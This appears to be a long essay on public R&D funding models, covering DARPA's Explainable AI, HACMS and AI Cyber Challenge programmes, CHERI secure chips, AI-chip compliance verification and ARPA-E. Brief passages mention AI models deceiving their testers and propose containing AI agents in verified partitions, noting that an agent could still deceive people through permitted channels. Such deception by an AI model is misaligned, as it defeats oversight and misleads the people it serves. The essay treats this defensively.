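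Most of that power belongs to programme managers, who usually come from a university, a company or a government laboratory and stay for three to five years. David Gunning, who ran the Explainable AI programme, was on loan from a national laboratory. During an earlier stint at DARPA, he managed the project that produced Siri, now Apple's voice assistant. A manager picks a problem, wins a budget for it and publishes a call for proposals. Several teams then get contracts to try different approaches, and the manager can drop a team or stop the whole project if the results are poor. The Explainable AI programme's call for proposals, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2016), offered procurement contracts and other negotiated agreements but ruled out grants.

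Short terms bring in new ideas, but they also mean that the person who cared most about a technology has often left by the time others need to be persuaded to use it.

Fuchs's earlier study of DARPA, *Rethinking the Role of the State in Technology Development* (2010), describes managers who ask researchers what is becoming possible, introduce people who have never worked together and fund several of them on a common theme. Critics of industrial policy tend to imagine a less collaborative process, in which an official picks winners alone. Companies and other funders take an idea more seriously once DARPA has funded it, which is a certification effect for a line of research instead of a company. If Fuchs is right, a count of papers and products from DARPA contracts would miss some of the benefit, because part of it appears in work that DARPA never funded. That also makes the benefit easy to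 exaggerate, since almost anything the researchers did later could be credited to DARPA.

### Explainable AI: testing explanations on people

DARPA launched Explainable AI in May 2017 because the armed forces expected to depend on machine-learning systems whose outputs nobody could explain. For example, an intelligence analyst might have to decide whether to include in a report a recommendation from software that searches huge collections of video. *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program* (Gunning and Aha, 2019) describes the goal as helping such users understand, appropriately trust and manage these systems. Eleven teams built explainable systems. Another team, led by the Florida Institute for Human and Machine Cognition, studied the psychology of explanation, and the Naval Research Laboratory was the evaluator.

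The teams tried different approaches. Raytheon BBN matched individual artificial neurons to concepts, so that its software could label an object a bicycle and give the two wheels and handlebars as the reason. Charles River Analytics systematically added and removed concepts to find which ones changed a model's output. Texas A&M trained a simple, readable model to imitate a complicated one.

The evaluation plan was much better than anything available for In-Q-Tel. Users would do a task with a system's full explanations, with partial explanations, with no explanations, and with a standard system that offered none. Comparing the same system with and without explanations isolates what the explanations add. Testing partial explanations helps identify which parts are useful, and comparison with the standard system shows whether a team sacrificed accuracy to make its system explainable.

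The plan also called for separate measures of whether users liked an explanation, whether they could predict what the system would do, how well they performed, and whether they trusted the system when they should. An explanation can score well on one of these and badly on another. Suppose an image classifier is right in 80 of 100 cases. An explanation so persuasive that the analyst accepts every answer leaves 20 errors in the report. A duller explanation that helps the analyst catch half of the errors, without rejecting any correct answers, leaves 10. Users might still prefer the persuasive one. A fund that judged interpretability start-ups by how much customers enjoyed the demonstration could easily back a company whose explanations leave more errors uncaught.

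The teams' results were mixed. Early studies by SRI International found that explanations substantially improved users' performance, and Rutgers University found that well-chosen examples helped people judge when to trust a model. Oregon State University tested four configurations of explanations, using heat maps of what mattered to an AI agent and displays of the rewards it expected, and found that none was clearly best. Its researchers suspected that users struggled to form a coherent picture of the agent because the agent had no coherent model of its task. Psychologists in the field also came to doubt the programme's starting assumption that the machine gives an explanation and the user absorbs it. People learn a lot about a system by testing it themselves, especially where it fails.

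DARPA later sponsored a public toolkit that collected the programme's software to help other organisations use it. The toolkit made adoption easier, but this is not evidence that anyone made better decisions.

### Whether today's interpretability tools came from the programme

Published histories suggest that current interpretability methods mostly did not come from DARPA's Explainable AI programme. *Mechanistic?* (Saphra and Wiegreffe, 2024) traces the term "mechanistic interpretability", which usually means reverse-engineering the computations inside a network, to researchers at OpenAI. Chris Olah coined it in 2020 to distinguish this work from saliency methods, which highlight the parts of an image that most affected a model's answer. Several Explainable AI teams relied on saliency methods, so Olah chose the name partly to mark a break with methods that DARPA was funding. A separate group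 of language researchers had been analysing networks since about 2016, before the programme began. The history of the field in *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) goes back to the 1980s and earlier and does not mention DARPA.

That omission is fairly weak evidence, because histories of ideas seldom record who funded the work. Some of the programme's research also resembles later research. Charles River's experiments with removing concepts are close to the causal tests that interpretability researchers now expect of one another. But the programme and later researchers may have drawn on the same earlier work. Raytheon BBN's work on labelling neurons, for instance, built on a 2015 paper.

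The programme also had unlucky timing. Its teams worked on pedestrian detection, Atari games and StarCraft, and then language models came to dominate the field. Olah and several colleagues moved from images to language in 2021, the year the programme ended. DARPA wrote its call for proposals in 2016 and could hardly have predicted which systems people would most want to understand five years later. A public fund making long commitments to interpretability today would run the same risk.

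DARPA's Explainable AI program produced research, but there is little evidence that it sped up the development of today's interpretability tools. Barez and colleagues say it is unclear whether current mechanistic methods can address the failures that matter most for safety, such as a model deceiving its testers.

### A verified kernel in a drone and a helicopter

The High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems (HACMS) program, which ran from 2012 to 2017, has a better claim to success. It used formal verification to protect vehicles from hackers. People who managed the program wrote the main account of it, *The HACMS program* (Fisher, Launchbury and Richards, 2017), but the paper describes the tests in enough detail for outsiders to judge them.

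At the start, a red team of professional hackers had six weeks with each vehicle, its documents and its source code. They connected to a small quadcopter in flight, told it to ignore its operator, crashed the operator's computer and took over the controls.

The researchers then replaced most of the quadcopter's software, rewriting much of it in a restricted programming language that prevents memory errors, which attackers often exploit. They also proved that the quadcopter would discard any message that was malformed or lacked the right credentials. The red team tried for another six weeks and could not break in. One DARPA expert said it was probably "the most secure UAV on the planet". But this was a weak test of formal methods, because the original quadcopter had no security and ordinary authentication might have stopped the first attack too.

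The next test was far more informative because it assumed that the attackers had already got in. It relied on seL4, the formally verified operating-system core. The protection worked as follows:

1. A kernel such as seL4 is the part of an operating system that has full control of the processor. Other programs depend on it for memory and for permission to communicate with one another.
2. Each program holds specific permissions, and the kernel refuses any request that goes beyond them.
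3. The engineers divided the quadcopter's mission computer into two partitions. One contained the verified, security-critical code, including everything that communicated with the ground. The other contained Linux, an ordinary unverified operating system, and a camera application.
4. Programs in the Linux partition had no permission to interfere with the critical code. An attacker there would need to find a mistake in the kernel or in the way the engineers had set up the permissions.
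5. The seL4 proofs rule out such mistakes in the kernel, provided that their assumptions hold.

The red team received full administrator access to the Linux partition and could run any code there. After six weeks, it had not escaped from the partition or disrupted the flight. In one test, it attacked while the quadcopter was in the air and destroyed the camera application, but did not affect any function needed for flying.

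Boeing set up the software of its Unmanned Little Bird, a helicopter large enough to carry two pilots, in a similar way. The safety pilot noticed no difference in how it handled. In the last phase, the engineers added a verified "geofence", which overrides other software to keep the aircraft inside a permitted area. Neither malware loaded by a malicious maintenance worker nor an infected camera could make the helicopter leave that area.

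A red team's failure over six weeks does not prove that nobody could succeed, but few security products are tested against attackers who have the source code and start with access to the machine.

### What the proof cost, and who used it

The seL4 kernel has about 10,000 lines of code, and its correctness proof has about 480,000. Design and programming took two person-years, the proof took eleven, and the team spent another nine improving its tools. At the same rate, proving the quadcopter's roughly 80,000 lines of high-assurance code fully correct would have taken 88 person-years. The engineers instead relied on full proofs for a few critical components and accepted weaker guarantees that took less work elsewhere. AI that writes proofs should reduce the work, but someone still has to decide what the software ought to do and check that the specification matches.

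The proofs also depend on assumptions. HACMS took the hardware to be correct and excluded physical attacks, and a jammed radio could still stop messages from arriving. CompCert, a formally verified compiler that translates programs into machine code, is an example of how such assumptions can fail. When the computer scientist John Regehr's team tested compilers with random programs, it found 325 bugs, including some in an unverified part of CompCert and in its model of the hardware. CompCert's verified middle part had none of the errors that the team found in every other compiler.

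An Australian research organisation had built and verified the seL4 kernel before HACMS began, so DARPA cannot claim credit for it. Fisher and colleagues report that the existence of seL4 and CompCert was crucial to DARPA's decision to fund the programme. DARPA paid to put the kernel in real vehicles and to have people attack them. This work seems unlikely to have happened without DARPA, because it is hard to think of a private investor who would have paid to rebuild a helicopter's software to test a proof.

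Adoption was slower. The researchers studied how to use their methods in ground robots, military trucks, ship control systems, weapons and satellites, producing a report each time and sometimes a demonstration. According to Fisher in *Formal Methods at Scale*, the programme's success led Congress to tell the Pentagon, in a defence act, to study the HACMS methods. The managers had hoped that contractors would be required to use them. Public funders can also lose interest in a safety technology just as companies are starting to use it. In 2020 seL4's supporters set up a foundation to maintain it, and the Chinese carmaker NIO later built vehicle software on it, but in 2021 Australia's national science agency, which by then housed the seL4 team, disbanded it.

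Fisher and colleagues give several reasons why companies hold back from formal verification. A 2006 estimate put the world's formal-methods experts at fewer than 5,000, verification delays a product's release, and verified software usually runs somewhat slower. Software companies also rarely pay for the damage their bugs cause. If some of them had to, verification might become a very good investment. Companies do adopt less demanding checks. Facebook built a tool that examines each code change in under ten minutes, but it proves the absence of only a few kinds of bug.

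HACMS may be more useful for AI than its subject suggests. Its design did not depend on the Linux partition behaving well, which is relevant because nobody can prove that a large language model will behave well. A developer could run an AI agent in a similar partition, with verified code controlling which files, networks and model weights it can reach. This would help prevent an agent from exceeding its permissions, but not from misusing them. An agent with permission to send email can still deceive whoever reads it, and a useful agent needs many permissions. Verified software also needs trustworthy chips, which is one reason for interest in CHERI, a secure-processor design that began in another DARPA programme.

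### A prize for repairing software

DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge (2023 to 2025) offered prizes for systems that could find and repair vulnerabilities in open-source software without human help. According to *SoK* (2026), an academic analysis of the competition, the organisers planted vulnerabilities in real C and Java projects and scored teams on what they found and repaired. Prizes totalled $29.5 million, and finalists had to agree to release their systems (DARPA, 2024). The results come from DARPA's announcements and its *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025).

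| | Semifinal, August 2024 | Final, August 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Planted vulnerabilities found | 22 (37%) | 54 of 63 (86%) |
| Planted vulnerabilities patched | 15 (25%) | 43 of 63 (68%) |
| Real vulnerabilities found | 1 | 18 |

DARPA's headline cost was about $152 per task. DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* defines this as the cost per successful task, so the same vulnerability could be counted more than once if several teams succeeded with it. The finalists spent $359,000 on computing and language models, or about $5,000 for each of the 72 distinct vulnerabilities they found. That is still less than many of the rewards companies pay outsiders for reporting serious bugs, but it excludes the prizes and two years of the teams' labour.

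A prize suited this problem because the organisers could plant vulnerabilities and check whether a system had repaired them. DARPA did not have to choose a technique in advance. Such a test is much harder to write for interpretability, which has no agreed list of right answers.

The scoring also favoured defence, because teams earned the most by patching vulnerabilities quickly, while an attacker only needs to find them. Attackers can use the published systems too, so how much defenders gain over attackers depends on whether the people who maintain important software use them first. DARPA and its health counterpart added $1.4 million in prizes for teams that used their tools on such software. Cybersecurity Dive later reported that open-source systems from the contest were already changing how people look for vulnerabilities and cost far less to run than Anthropic's Claude Mythos. Private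 laboratories have built this capability without a prize, so DARPA's additional contribution was probably to make it cheap and open to everyone.

DARPA's newer programmes examine the AI models themselves. AI Quantified seeks mathematical guarantees about when a model will perform well, and SABER attacks AI-enabled military systems to find their weaknesses. Patrick Shafto, who led the Rutgers team in Explainable AI, later joined DARPA and managed AI Quantified, a small example of the networks that Fuchs describes.

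### The programmes that people forget

The internet and stealth aircraft, the successes DARPA's admirers usually mention, don't show how often its programmes succeed, because people choose these examples by starting with a famous technology and finding DARPA in its history. If one agency ran 500 programmes and another ran 50, and each produced five technologies that changed the world, their lists of successes would look equally impressive, although the first agency would have succeeded 1% of the time and the second 10%. A government deciding whether to copy DARPA needs to know about its other programmes too. The same caution applies to HACMS, which people write about because it worked.

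The Strategic Computing Initiative is a fairer test because DARPA announced its goals beforehand. Between 1983 and 1993, DARPA spent about $1 billion on a plan to achieve machine intelligence within ten years. New chips and computers would support new AI software, which would run a self-driving vehicle, an assistant for fighter pilots and a system for managing naval battles. Alex Roland and Philip Shiman recount the program's history in *Strategic Computing* (2002). DARPA did not achieve machine intelligence or integrate the separate pieces as planned, but its work on parallel computing and self-driving vehicles helped later projects.

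In the late 1980s Jacob Schwartz, the new head of DARPA's computing office, cut its AI research severely because he did not think AI was the next big thing. His view was reasonable given the disappointing software of the time, but it looks strange now. Admirers count the freedom to stop a project among DARPA's strengths, but that freedom is only useful if the manager can tell whether a project will never work or just needs more time.

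The planners of an AI safety programme could repeat the initiative's mistake by promising, for example, a fully interpretable language model in five years and making every other project depend on it. The managers of HACMS chose an easier task. They started with a kernel that had already been formally verified, and they could show a hardened quadcopter after 16 months.

### Which safety technologies suit this kind of funding

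In *Funding Breakthrough Research* (2019), Azoulay, Fuchs, Goldstein and Kearney say they think the model suits research that serves a definite mission, on an early-stage technology, in a field where good ideas have trouble finding money or users. By "early-stage" they mean at the bottom of an S-curve. A new technology often improves slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again as it approaches its limits. Private investors tend to arrive once progress is visibly fast.

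Formal verification fitted this description well in 2012, when it had a few striking results, too few experts and hardly any customers. Interpretability fits less well today because, although its methods are immature, the leading AI laboratories already employ researchers to work on them. A public programme would add most by funding work that those laboratories have little reason to do, such as independent tests of the methods' reliability. Compliance verification may fit best, because it has a clear purpose, young technology and almost no private buyers, but a foreign government may distrust a device from an American defence agency.

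There are few statistics on whether DARPA's model works at DARPA. Better evidence comes from ARPA-E, an energy agency built on the same model, where researchers have compared companies that won awards with companies that did not.

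## CHERI: public money for secure processors

The proofs behind DARPA's hardened helicopter depended on its processor working correctly, and they covered only a few critical components. Most software will never have such a proof. CHERI (Capability Hardware Enhanced RISC Instructions) changes the processor instead, so that a very common kind of programming mistake stops the program rather than letting an attacker take it over. American and then British public bodies have supported it since 2010, and the first commercial chips are only now arriving.

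### One attack on two chips

A program stores its data in numbered memory locations, and a pointer holds the number of one of them. In C and C++, the languages behind most operating systems, a program can add to a pointer and write to the resulting location. The University of Cambridge team that helped to design CHERI blames conventional processors as well as these languages for protecting memory only coarsely, which turns many small errors into security holes. Memory errors account for around 70% of reported vulnerabilities.

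Suppose a program sets aside 16 bytes, at locations 1000 to 1015, for a user's name. The next 8 bytes hold the return address, which tells the processor where to continue after it has dealt with the name. The programmer forgot to check the name's length, and an attacker sends 24 bytes. On an ordinary chip with no other defences, the attack works like this:

1. The program copies the first 16 bytes into the space for the name.
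2. It keeps copying. Locations 1016 to 1023 belong to the same program, so the processor allows the write, and the attacker's last 8 bytes replace the return address.
3. The processor reads the new return address and jumps to whatever code the attacker chose.

On a CHERI chip, the pointer is a "capability". It contains the location, the range of memory the program may use it to access (here 1000 to 1015) and permissions, such as to read and write but not run code. The program writes the first 16 bytes as before. When it tries to write the seventeenth to location 1016, which is out of bounds, the processor raises an error before anything in memory changes.

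The attacker cannot simply forge a better capability. The processor keeps a hidden one-bit tag for each one and clears the tag if a program overwrites the capability with ordinary data. Programs can narrow a capability's bounds but never widen them.

The program may still crash, which is dangerous in a car's braking system but usually less harmful than an attacker taking control. CHERI also does not stop attackers from using stolen passwords. Programmers can also use capabilities to divide a program into compartments, so that a flaw in the part that displays images does not expose the encryption keys. *CHERI adoption and diffusion research* (2024), commissioned by Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, found that this use of capabilities was less mature than basic memory protection.

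### From DARPA to the Morello board

DARPA supported CHERI at both Cambridge and SRI International, an American research institute, through at least four programmes. Arm, the British company whose processor designs are in almost every phone, began working with the Cambridge team in 2014.

Britain launched its own programme, Digital Security by Design, in 2019. The government committed £70 million and expected £117 million from industry. Light Blue Touchpaper (2019), the Cambridge security group's blog, listed Arm, Microsoft and Google among the companies involved. The largest award, £37.5 million, went to Arm for Morello, a prototype board with a high-end processor. Arm had planned to release the board in 2021 but released it in 2022. The programme also spent £9.6 million on academic projects, £8.2 million on software, about £12 million on industrial demonstrations and £3.6 million on a social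 science centre that studied why companies adopt or avoid secure hardware.

The original plan was for Arm to put CHERI into a standard design. At least one of the big operating systems would then use it, and hundreds of millions of people would carry devices that included it. That now looks unlikely for some years. Arm says it remains interested, but its customers want the space on the chip for other features.

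The more promising route was not part of the plan. Microsoft researchers worked out how to fit CHERI onto the cheapest microcontrollers, the small processors inside industrial equipment and household devices, and published the resulting design, CHERIoT, in September 2022. They used RISC-V, an open standard that does not require a licence from Arm. The programme's managers then paid lowRISC, a non-profit chip developer, to build test boards for CHERIoT.

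The state had picked a good technology but the wrong first market. Its managers could correct the mistake because they were free to add projects and another government department provided extra money. A fund that had invested only in Arm's route would have had an excellent prototype but no market for it.

### What the evaluators could and could not measure

The consultancy RSM followed the programme from 2020 and wrote the *Final Impact Evaluation Report* (2025) for UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the public body that ran the programme. RSM used "contribution analysis", which meant setting out the steps by which the money should lead to safer products, then using records and interviews to check which steps had happened and whether the programme had plausibly helped.

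The evaluation had no comparison group. RSM and UKRI agreed early on that one was not feasible, because there were few projects and the rejected applicants would probably have moved to other kinds of security work. That is reasonable, but the evaluators also relied on early interviews suggesting that industry would never produce such hardware unaided, a claim an evaluation ought to test. In the final round of interviews, 21 of the 25 interviewees had received awards and two were outside experts.

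The programme beat many of its targets. For instance, it recorded 405 new jobs against a target of 100, although RSM could not tell how many would have existed without the programme. It missed its target of 200 companies giving Morello a positive assessment, because fewer than 200 companies took part. RSM could not measure any effect on cyberattacks, exports or productivity, because in July 2025 there was still no CHERI product on the market.

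The most impressive figure is £238 million of private investment, twice the target. It combines very different kinds of spending:

| Type | Amount | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Aligned | £132 million | Related work outside the funded projects, by companies such as Microsoft, Google and Amazon |
| Accompanying | £102 million | Extra spending on funded projects, mostly by Arm on Morello |
| Pledged | £4.4 million | Companies' agreed share of project costs |
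| Follow-on (not in the total) | £190 million | Companies' forecasts of future spending |

Arm's spending is the most likely to be additional, because it is hard to see why Arm would have built Morello alone. The aligned spending is less likely to be, because Google and Microsoft lose a great deal to memory errors and had their own reasons to look for a remedy. If all the spending on funded projects depended on the grants and none of the aligned spending did, the programme brought in about £106 million of private money rather than £238 million. We cannot tell from the evaluation which figure is closer.

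The total included staff time as well as cash. UKRI valued the work of companies that received Morello boards by multiplying 540 months of staff time by a typical software developer's pay.

### Chips on sale, more or less

SCI Semiconductor was founded in 2022 to sell CHERI microcontrollers. In 2025 lowRISC announced that SCI's first commercial chip, ICENI, would be available in the second half of that year. The first batch was back from the factory by March 2026, when one of SCI's founders showed it in CHERIoT's *ICENI on a development board* (2026). By September the company had more than £2 million in orders and £7.7 million in government contracts, according to Today's Startup News' *SCI Semiconductor Raises £5M* (2026). In November, Hackett's trade notice *SCI Semiconductor* (2026) still described the ICENI range as under development.

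SCI has also received state-backed venture investment in the strict sense. The Northern Powerhouse Investment Fund II is a £660 million public fund for smaller companies in the north of England. Its managers led SCI's £2.5 million round in 2025 and its £5 million round in September 2026. The fund's purpose is to support regional growth, not computer security, and SCI has its headquarters in Sheffield.

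SCI described the second round as heavily oversubscribed, with investors offering more than it wanted to take. Private investors may have come because public money had already paid for the technology and led the previous round, which would be a certification effect. Or they might have filled the whole round themselves by then, in which case the public fund displaced private money. Public investment is more likely to have been additional in the earlier, smaller round, because SCI had no chip to show at the time.

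Another company, Codasip, announced the first commercial CHERI processor design in 2023. In October 2026 the chipmaker onsemi bought Codasip's low-end RISC-V business for $14.5 million. Jon Peddie Research's *Onsemi picks up Codasip’s low-end RISC-V business for $14.5 million* (2026) took the modest price as a sign that it is hard to make money from basic processor designs. SCI may face the same difficulty in the market it is entering, whatever the merits of CHERI.

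The British government has continued to fund CHERI. DSIT's 2025 tender, *Adoption of Cheri Technology II*, said that the technology was commercially viable but that private companies underinvested in it, and that the progress so far could become outdated. UKRI's *£21 million backing for technology to stop cyberattackers* then announced almost £15 million for SCI, lowRISC and the chip company EnSilica to put CHERI into products, and £6.1 million for supporting software. With the original £70 million and £30 million from other departments, British public commitments come to about £120 million, excluding any DARPA funding.

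Hardly any of this creates a customer. Under the rules in Innovate UK Business Connect's *Contracts for Innovation* (2025), the software competition does not cover buying any resulting product, and the government can end the funding after a review in March 2026. That is prudent with public money but does little to reassure a carmaker that needs a supplier for fifteen years. The 2024 DSIT study recommended that departments require, or at least recommend, "memory safety" in what they buy, and RSM was still suggesting something similar a year later.

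European law may help more. The first duties under the European Union's Cyber Resilience Act, on reporting, took effect in September 2026, and wider security requirements for digital products will follow. SCI markets its chips as a way to comply, but the law does not require CHERI, and manufacturers will look for the cheapest way to satisfy it.

### Why a better chip has to wait

Chip designers will not build hardware that has no software, because nobody would buy it, and programmers will not adapt their software to hardware that does not exist. A start-up can solve at most half of this problem.

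Adapting a large body of software to CHERI takes a lot of work, even though projects in the British programme typically changed less than 0.1% of the code when they moved applications. If a phone's software runs to 100 million lines, 0.1% is 100,000 lines, which engineers must find and fix before recompiling and testing all of it. Capabilities also take up twice as much memory as ordinary 64-bit pointers, so code that assumes the old size can break in obscure ways. Products such as a new microcontroller for an industrial valve make a better first market because they have far less old code to adapt.

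Early users also had to put up with unfinished tools. *Biting the CHERI bullet* (2025) describes a trial in which several teams moved defence software to CHERI, and many of the companies complained about the stability of the hardware, the operating system or the tools. The CHERI Alliance, the technology's trade association, replied in *Recent advances in CHERI enhancing stability, maturity, and accessibility* that Morello was a research platform and never a commercial product. That is true, but Morello was also the only CHERI hardware most companies could try.

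Another obstacle is finding someone to pay for CHERI. Buyers can see that a phone has a better camera, but not that it has fewer exploitable memory errors, and most consumers who worry about security will not pay extra for it. The DSIT study found that engineers and security specialists knew about CHERI, while the senior managers who would approve the spending mostly did not. It suggested selling CHERI to them as a way to save on maintenance. This is probably good advice, and it applies to AI safety tools too, because saving time on fixes is easier to sell than preventing a disaster.

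### Was public money decisive?

CHERI itself very probably needed public money. Researchers had known about the underlying weakness since the 1970s, but the market had not fixed it. DARPA paid for nine years of work before Britain's programme began, and no venture fund waits that long for a first prototype. The microcontroller version, which SCI exists to sell, began as Microsoft's own research. That counts in favour of private initiative, but Microsoft was adapting an architecture developed with public money.

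Public money was less clearly decisive for memory-safe hardware in general. In 2018 Arm announced a simpler technique called memory tagging. The processor gives each 16-byte block of memory one of 16 tags, and a pointer works only if its tag matches. An attacker guessing at random will be right about one time in sixteen, so the protection is weaker than CHERI's, but existing software needs much less work to use it. Apple built a strengthened version into the iPhone 17 in 2025. Private companies therefore brought better memory protection to phones, a market Digital Security by Design had hoped to reach, while CHERI was still on test boards.

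The programme paid for stronger protection than companies were developing anyway, and for a chance of getting it into cheap devices whose makers would never have developed protection like Apple's. This may well be worth £120 million, but nobody has estimated how many months sooner the protection will arrive because of the programme.

AI makes the answer harder to predict. Models that find vulnerabilities quickly make old software more dangerous to run, which strengthens the case for a chip that blocks whole classes of attack. Moving software to CHERI takes less work when models can repair or rewrite code quickly, but it is also less necessary, because the same models can remove vulnerabilities from the software itself.

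### From memory errors to AI chips

CHERI alone cannot keep a model's weights secret from someone who controls the computer they run on, or prove to an outsider what the computer did. Such proof usually relies on "attestation". The manufacturer puts a secret key inside the chip. The chip computes a short fingerprint of the software it has loaded and signs it with the key, and an outsider checks the signature against the manufacturer's public records. Nvidia's data-centre chips already offer a version of this, and also encrypt data and models in use, because cloud customers want to keep secrets from their provider. A treaty inspector would want to know much more, such as how much computation went into training a particular model.

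*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025), by James Petrie, Onni Aarne, Nora Ammann and David Dalrymple, proposes placing a small, auditable processor beside each AI chip to check that work follows agreed rules before it proceeds, and sealing both in a tamper-resistant enclosure. CHERI could be useful in that processor and in the RISC-V controllers that Nvidia already builds into its chips to manage them, since a memory error in a controller could expose everything it protects. In a related project from the £21 million package, lowRISC is preparing a CHERI processor core for high-security platforms such as OpenTitan, according to SecurityBrief UK. OpenTitan is an open design for chips that check whether a machine has started with genuine software.

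But CHERI protects a chip's owner from outsiders who exploit software errors, whereas compliance verification has to work against the owner, who may be a government with the time and laboratory equipment to attack the chip physically. CHERI's capabilities offer no protection against physical attacks. Verification therefore has to depend mostly on the tamper-resistant enclosure and the secret key, which are the less mature parts of the design.

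Philanthropists have supported much of the early research. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, financed largely by the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, and Longview Philanthropy have both invited proposals for hardware of this kind. The philanthropic grants appear to be far smaller than the £37.5 million Arm received for a single prototype. The nearest public equivalent is Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency. Dalrymple directed its £59 million Safeguarded AI programme, which was mainly for mathematical guarantees about AI systems rather than chips.

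Some of CHERI's difficulties would be milder with AI chips. Data centres replace them every few years, whereas telecoms equipment and cars stay in use far longer. If the new security features were in a separate controller, AI developers would not have to rewrite their models. A handful of companies buy most of the chips, and governments know who they are.

A handful of companies also design them, so the comparison with SCI does not hold here. Thousands of manufacturers buy microcontrollers, so SCI can start with a few that care about security and expand. A start-up with a better verification processor has to persuade Nvidia or one of its few rivals to include it. The phone market was similarly concentrated, and a £37.5 million grant, a working prototype and Arm's participation were not enough to get CHERI into phones.

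A state that invests in a chip designer can at least ask for such features. Britain invested in Fractile in November 2026, according to the Cabinet Office's *Sovereign AI and British Business Bank invest in British firm* (2026). A state can insist on these features if it is a large customer or controls export licences. For compliance verification, such pressure probably matters more than the investment, because the chip's buyer doesn't benefit from being checked.

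## ARPA-E: more patents, no clear commercial advantage

Clean energy, like a chip that reports on its owner, is hard to sell because the buyer pays for it while most of the benefit goes to other people. The electricity is the same whichever plant made it, so a start-up has to compete on price with coal and gas. Goldstein, Doblinger and colleagues (2020), in *Patenting and business outcomes for cleantech startups funded by ARPA-E*, point out that the label "clean" has value only when customers and investors recognise the harm that existing technologies do. The label "safe" may work the same way for AI. A thoroughly inspected model and an uninspected one can give identical answers to an everyday question, and a customer who sees no danger has no reason to pay for the inspection.

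Between 2006 and 2008, venture investors put a lot of money into clean technology, or "cleantech", expecting a few big winners to pay for the rest, as in software and medicine. But the technologies took longer and cost more to develop, established suppliers already sold the same electricity and fuel, and returns were poor. Funding then fell sharply.

The Advanced Research Projects Agency–Energy (ARPA-E), part of the Department of Energy, started work in 2009, soon after the investors left. Norman Augustine, the founder of In-Q-Tel, had chaired the National Academies panel that called for an energy agency modelled on DARPA. ARPA-E's annual budget has ranged from about $200 million to $450 million, according to Hiar (2026) in *Trump funding cuts threaten US energy innovation, National Academies warns*.

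### Funding what others overlook

ARPA-E looks for "white space", technical areas that other funders neglect. Its first choices fit that aim. Of the 25 young companies it funded in 2010, nine worked on energy storage, a field that accounted for only 6% of American cleantech start-ups. It funded one solar company, while the Department of Energy's Office of Energy Efficiency and Renewable Energy (EERE), which plans its spending around the expected development of existing technologies, funded eight.

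Programme directors serve three-year terms, and each designs a programme around a technical target. For example, the target of a 2010 programme was electric-car batteries that would cost $250 per kilowatt-hour, when a typical system cost $800 to $1,200. Applicants send a short concept paper, and ARPA-E encourages some of them to submit a full proposal. Outside experts score the proposals, the applicants reply to the criticism, and the programme director recommends which ones to fund.

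ARPA-E funds projects through cooperative agreements, a kind of grant under which its staff help manage the work. The staff set milestones and can change or end a project that misses them. Other advisers help project teams look for customers and investors. ARPA-E takes no shares, so its record is evidence about active management and early public funding rather than venture investment in the strict sense.

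### Overruling the reviewers

Most public research funders rank proposals by reviewers' scores, which tends to favour ideas that nobody dislikes. ARPA-E also collects scores, but its programme directors can ignore them. Goldstein and Kearney (2024), in *Uncertainty and Individual Discretion in Allocating Research Funds*, used the agency's internal records to find out how often directors do so. They examined 1,216 proposals from 2009 to 2015 and the 165 resulting projects completed by the end of 2015.

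For each programme, they worked out which proposals would have won on the reviewers' average scores alone. If a director funded nine proposals, for example, the winners would have been the nine with the highest scores. Of the finished projects, 55% would not have been funded this way. The figure would have been about 69% if directors had ignored the scores, so the directors agreed with the reviewers to some extent.

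They also tended to favor proposals that divided the reviewers. Suppose one proposal scores 3, 3 and 3 out of 5, and another scores 1, 3 and 5, so that both average 3. Goldstein and Kearney's estimates imply that the second was about 27 percentage points more likely to be funded, though that estimate is less robust when the analysis excludes proposals with fewer than three reviews. A more robust result is that one enthusiastic reviewer helped a proposal, while one hostile reviewer did it little harm. Researchers may share this preference. In an experiment by Shrader and co-authors (2023), biomedical scientists also preferred to fund projects on which reviewers disagreed.

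The projects that directors funded despite low reviewer scores did about as well as the others on publications, patents and early commercial interest. This is reassuring, but it does not prove that the directors judged better than the reviewers. Showing that would require knowing what happened to the high-scoring proposals the directors turned down, and those never became ARPA-E projects. The measures also cover only a few years, and the companies themselves reported much of the commercial progress.

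Interpretability researchers disagree about which methods work, so a public fund that averaged their scores would probably fund the least controversial proposals. A director with discretion could back a disputed method. But AI safety is a small field, and a director would know many applicants personally. ARPA-E reassigns a proposal when a director has a conflict of interest, which is easier in an agency that covers all of energy.

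### Comparing 25 start-ups with 1,262 others

Goldstein, Doblinger, Baker and Anadon wanted to know whether ARPA-E's companies did better than they would have done otherwise. They assembled data on 1,287 American cleantech companies founded between 2005 and 2010 and divided them into four groups:

- the 25 start-ups that ARPA-E funded in 2010
- start-ups that ARPA-E rejected that year but publicly "encouraged"
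- start-ups that EERE funded
- all the others

They left out companies with the department's small-business grants from the main analysis, because these were too different to compare.

The encouraged applicants are the most interesting comparison because these companies also wanted ARPA-E's money and came fairly close to getting it. ARPA-E rejected 565 applications but published a list of 100 that it thought other funders should notice.

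To compare patents, Goldstein and colleagues used a Poisson model, a standard method for counts. In simplified form, it looks like this:

Expected patents = e^(a + b × award + adjustments)

"Award" is 1 for a company with ARPA-E funding and 0 for one without. The adjustments cover the company's age, its field, and the patents and venture money it had before 2010. Because b is in the exponent and was estimated at 0.716, an award multiplies the expected number of patents by e^0.716, or about 2.05. A company expected to file three patents between 2011 and 2014 without an award would therefore be expected to file about six with one.

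When the model adjusts only for age and field, ARPA-E's companies appear to patent four times as fast as other start-ups. Half of that advantage disappears once the model also adjusts for earlier patents and venture funding. ARPA-E had picked companies that were already ahead. More than half of them had raised venture capital before 2010, compared with 18% of the encouraged applicants.

Goldstein and colleagues then repeated the analysis on a matched sample of 238 companies, including 23 of ARPA-E's 25. Each funded company needed counterparts in the same field and age group that matched it on whether they had any earlier patents and any earlier venture capital. For the yes-or-no outcomes (acquisition, stock market listing and survival), they used a logit model, in which a result of 2 means that the odds doubled.

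The table converts the matched results into multiples of the figure for other cleantech start-ups, which is set to 1. The ranges are 95% confidence intervals, calculated from the published coefficients and standard errors.

| Outcome | ARPA-E companies | Encouraged but rejected | EERE companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patents filed, 2011–2014 | 2.2 (1.5–3.2) | 0.6 (0.3–1.2) | 0.8 (0.6–1.2) |
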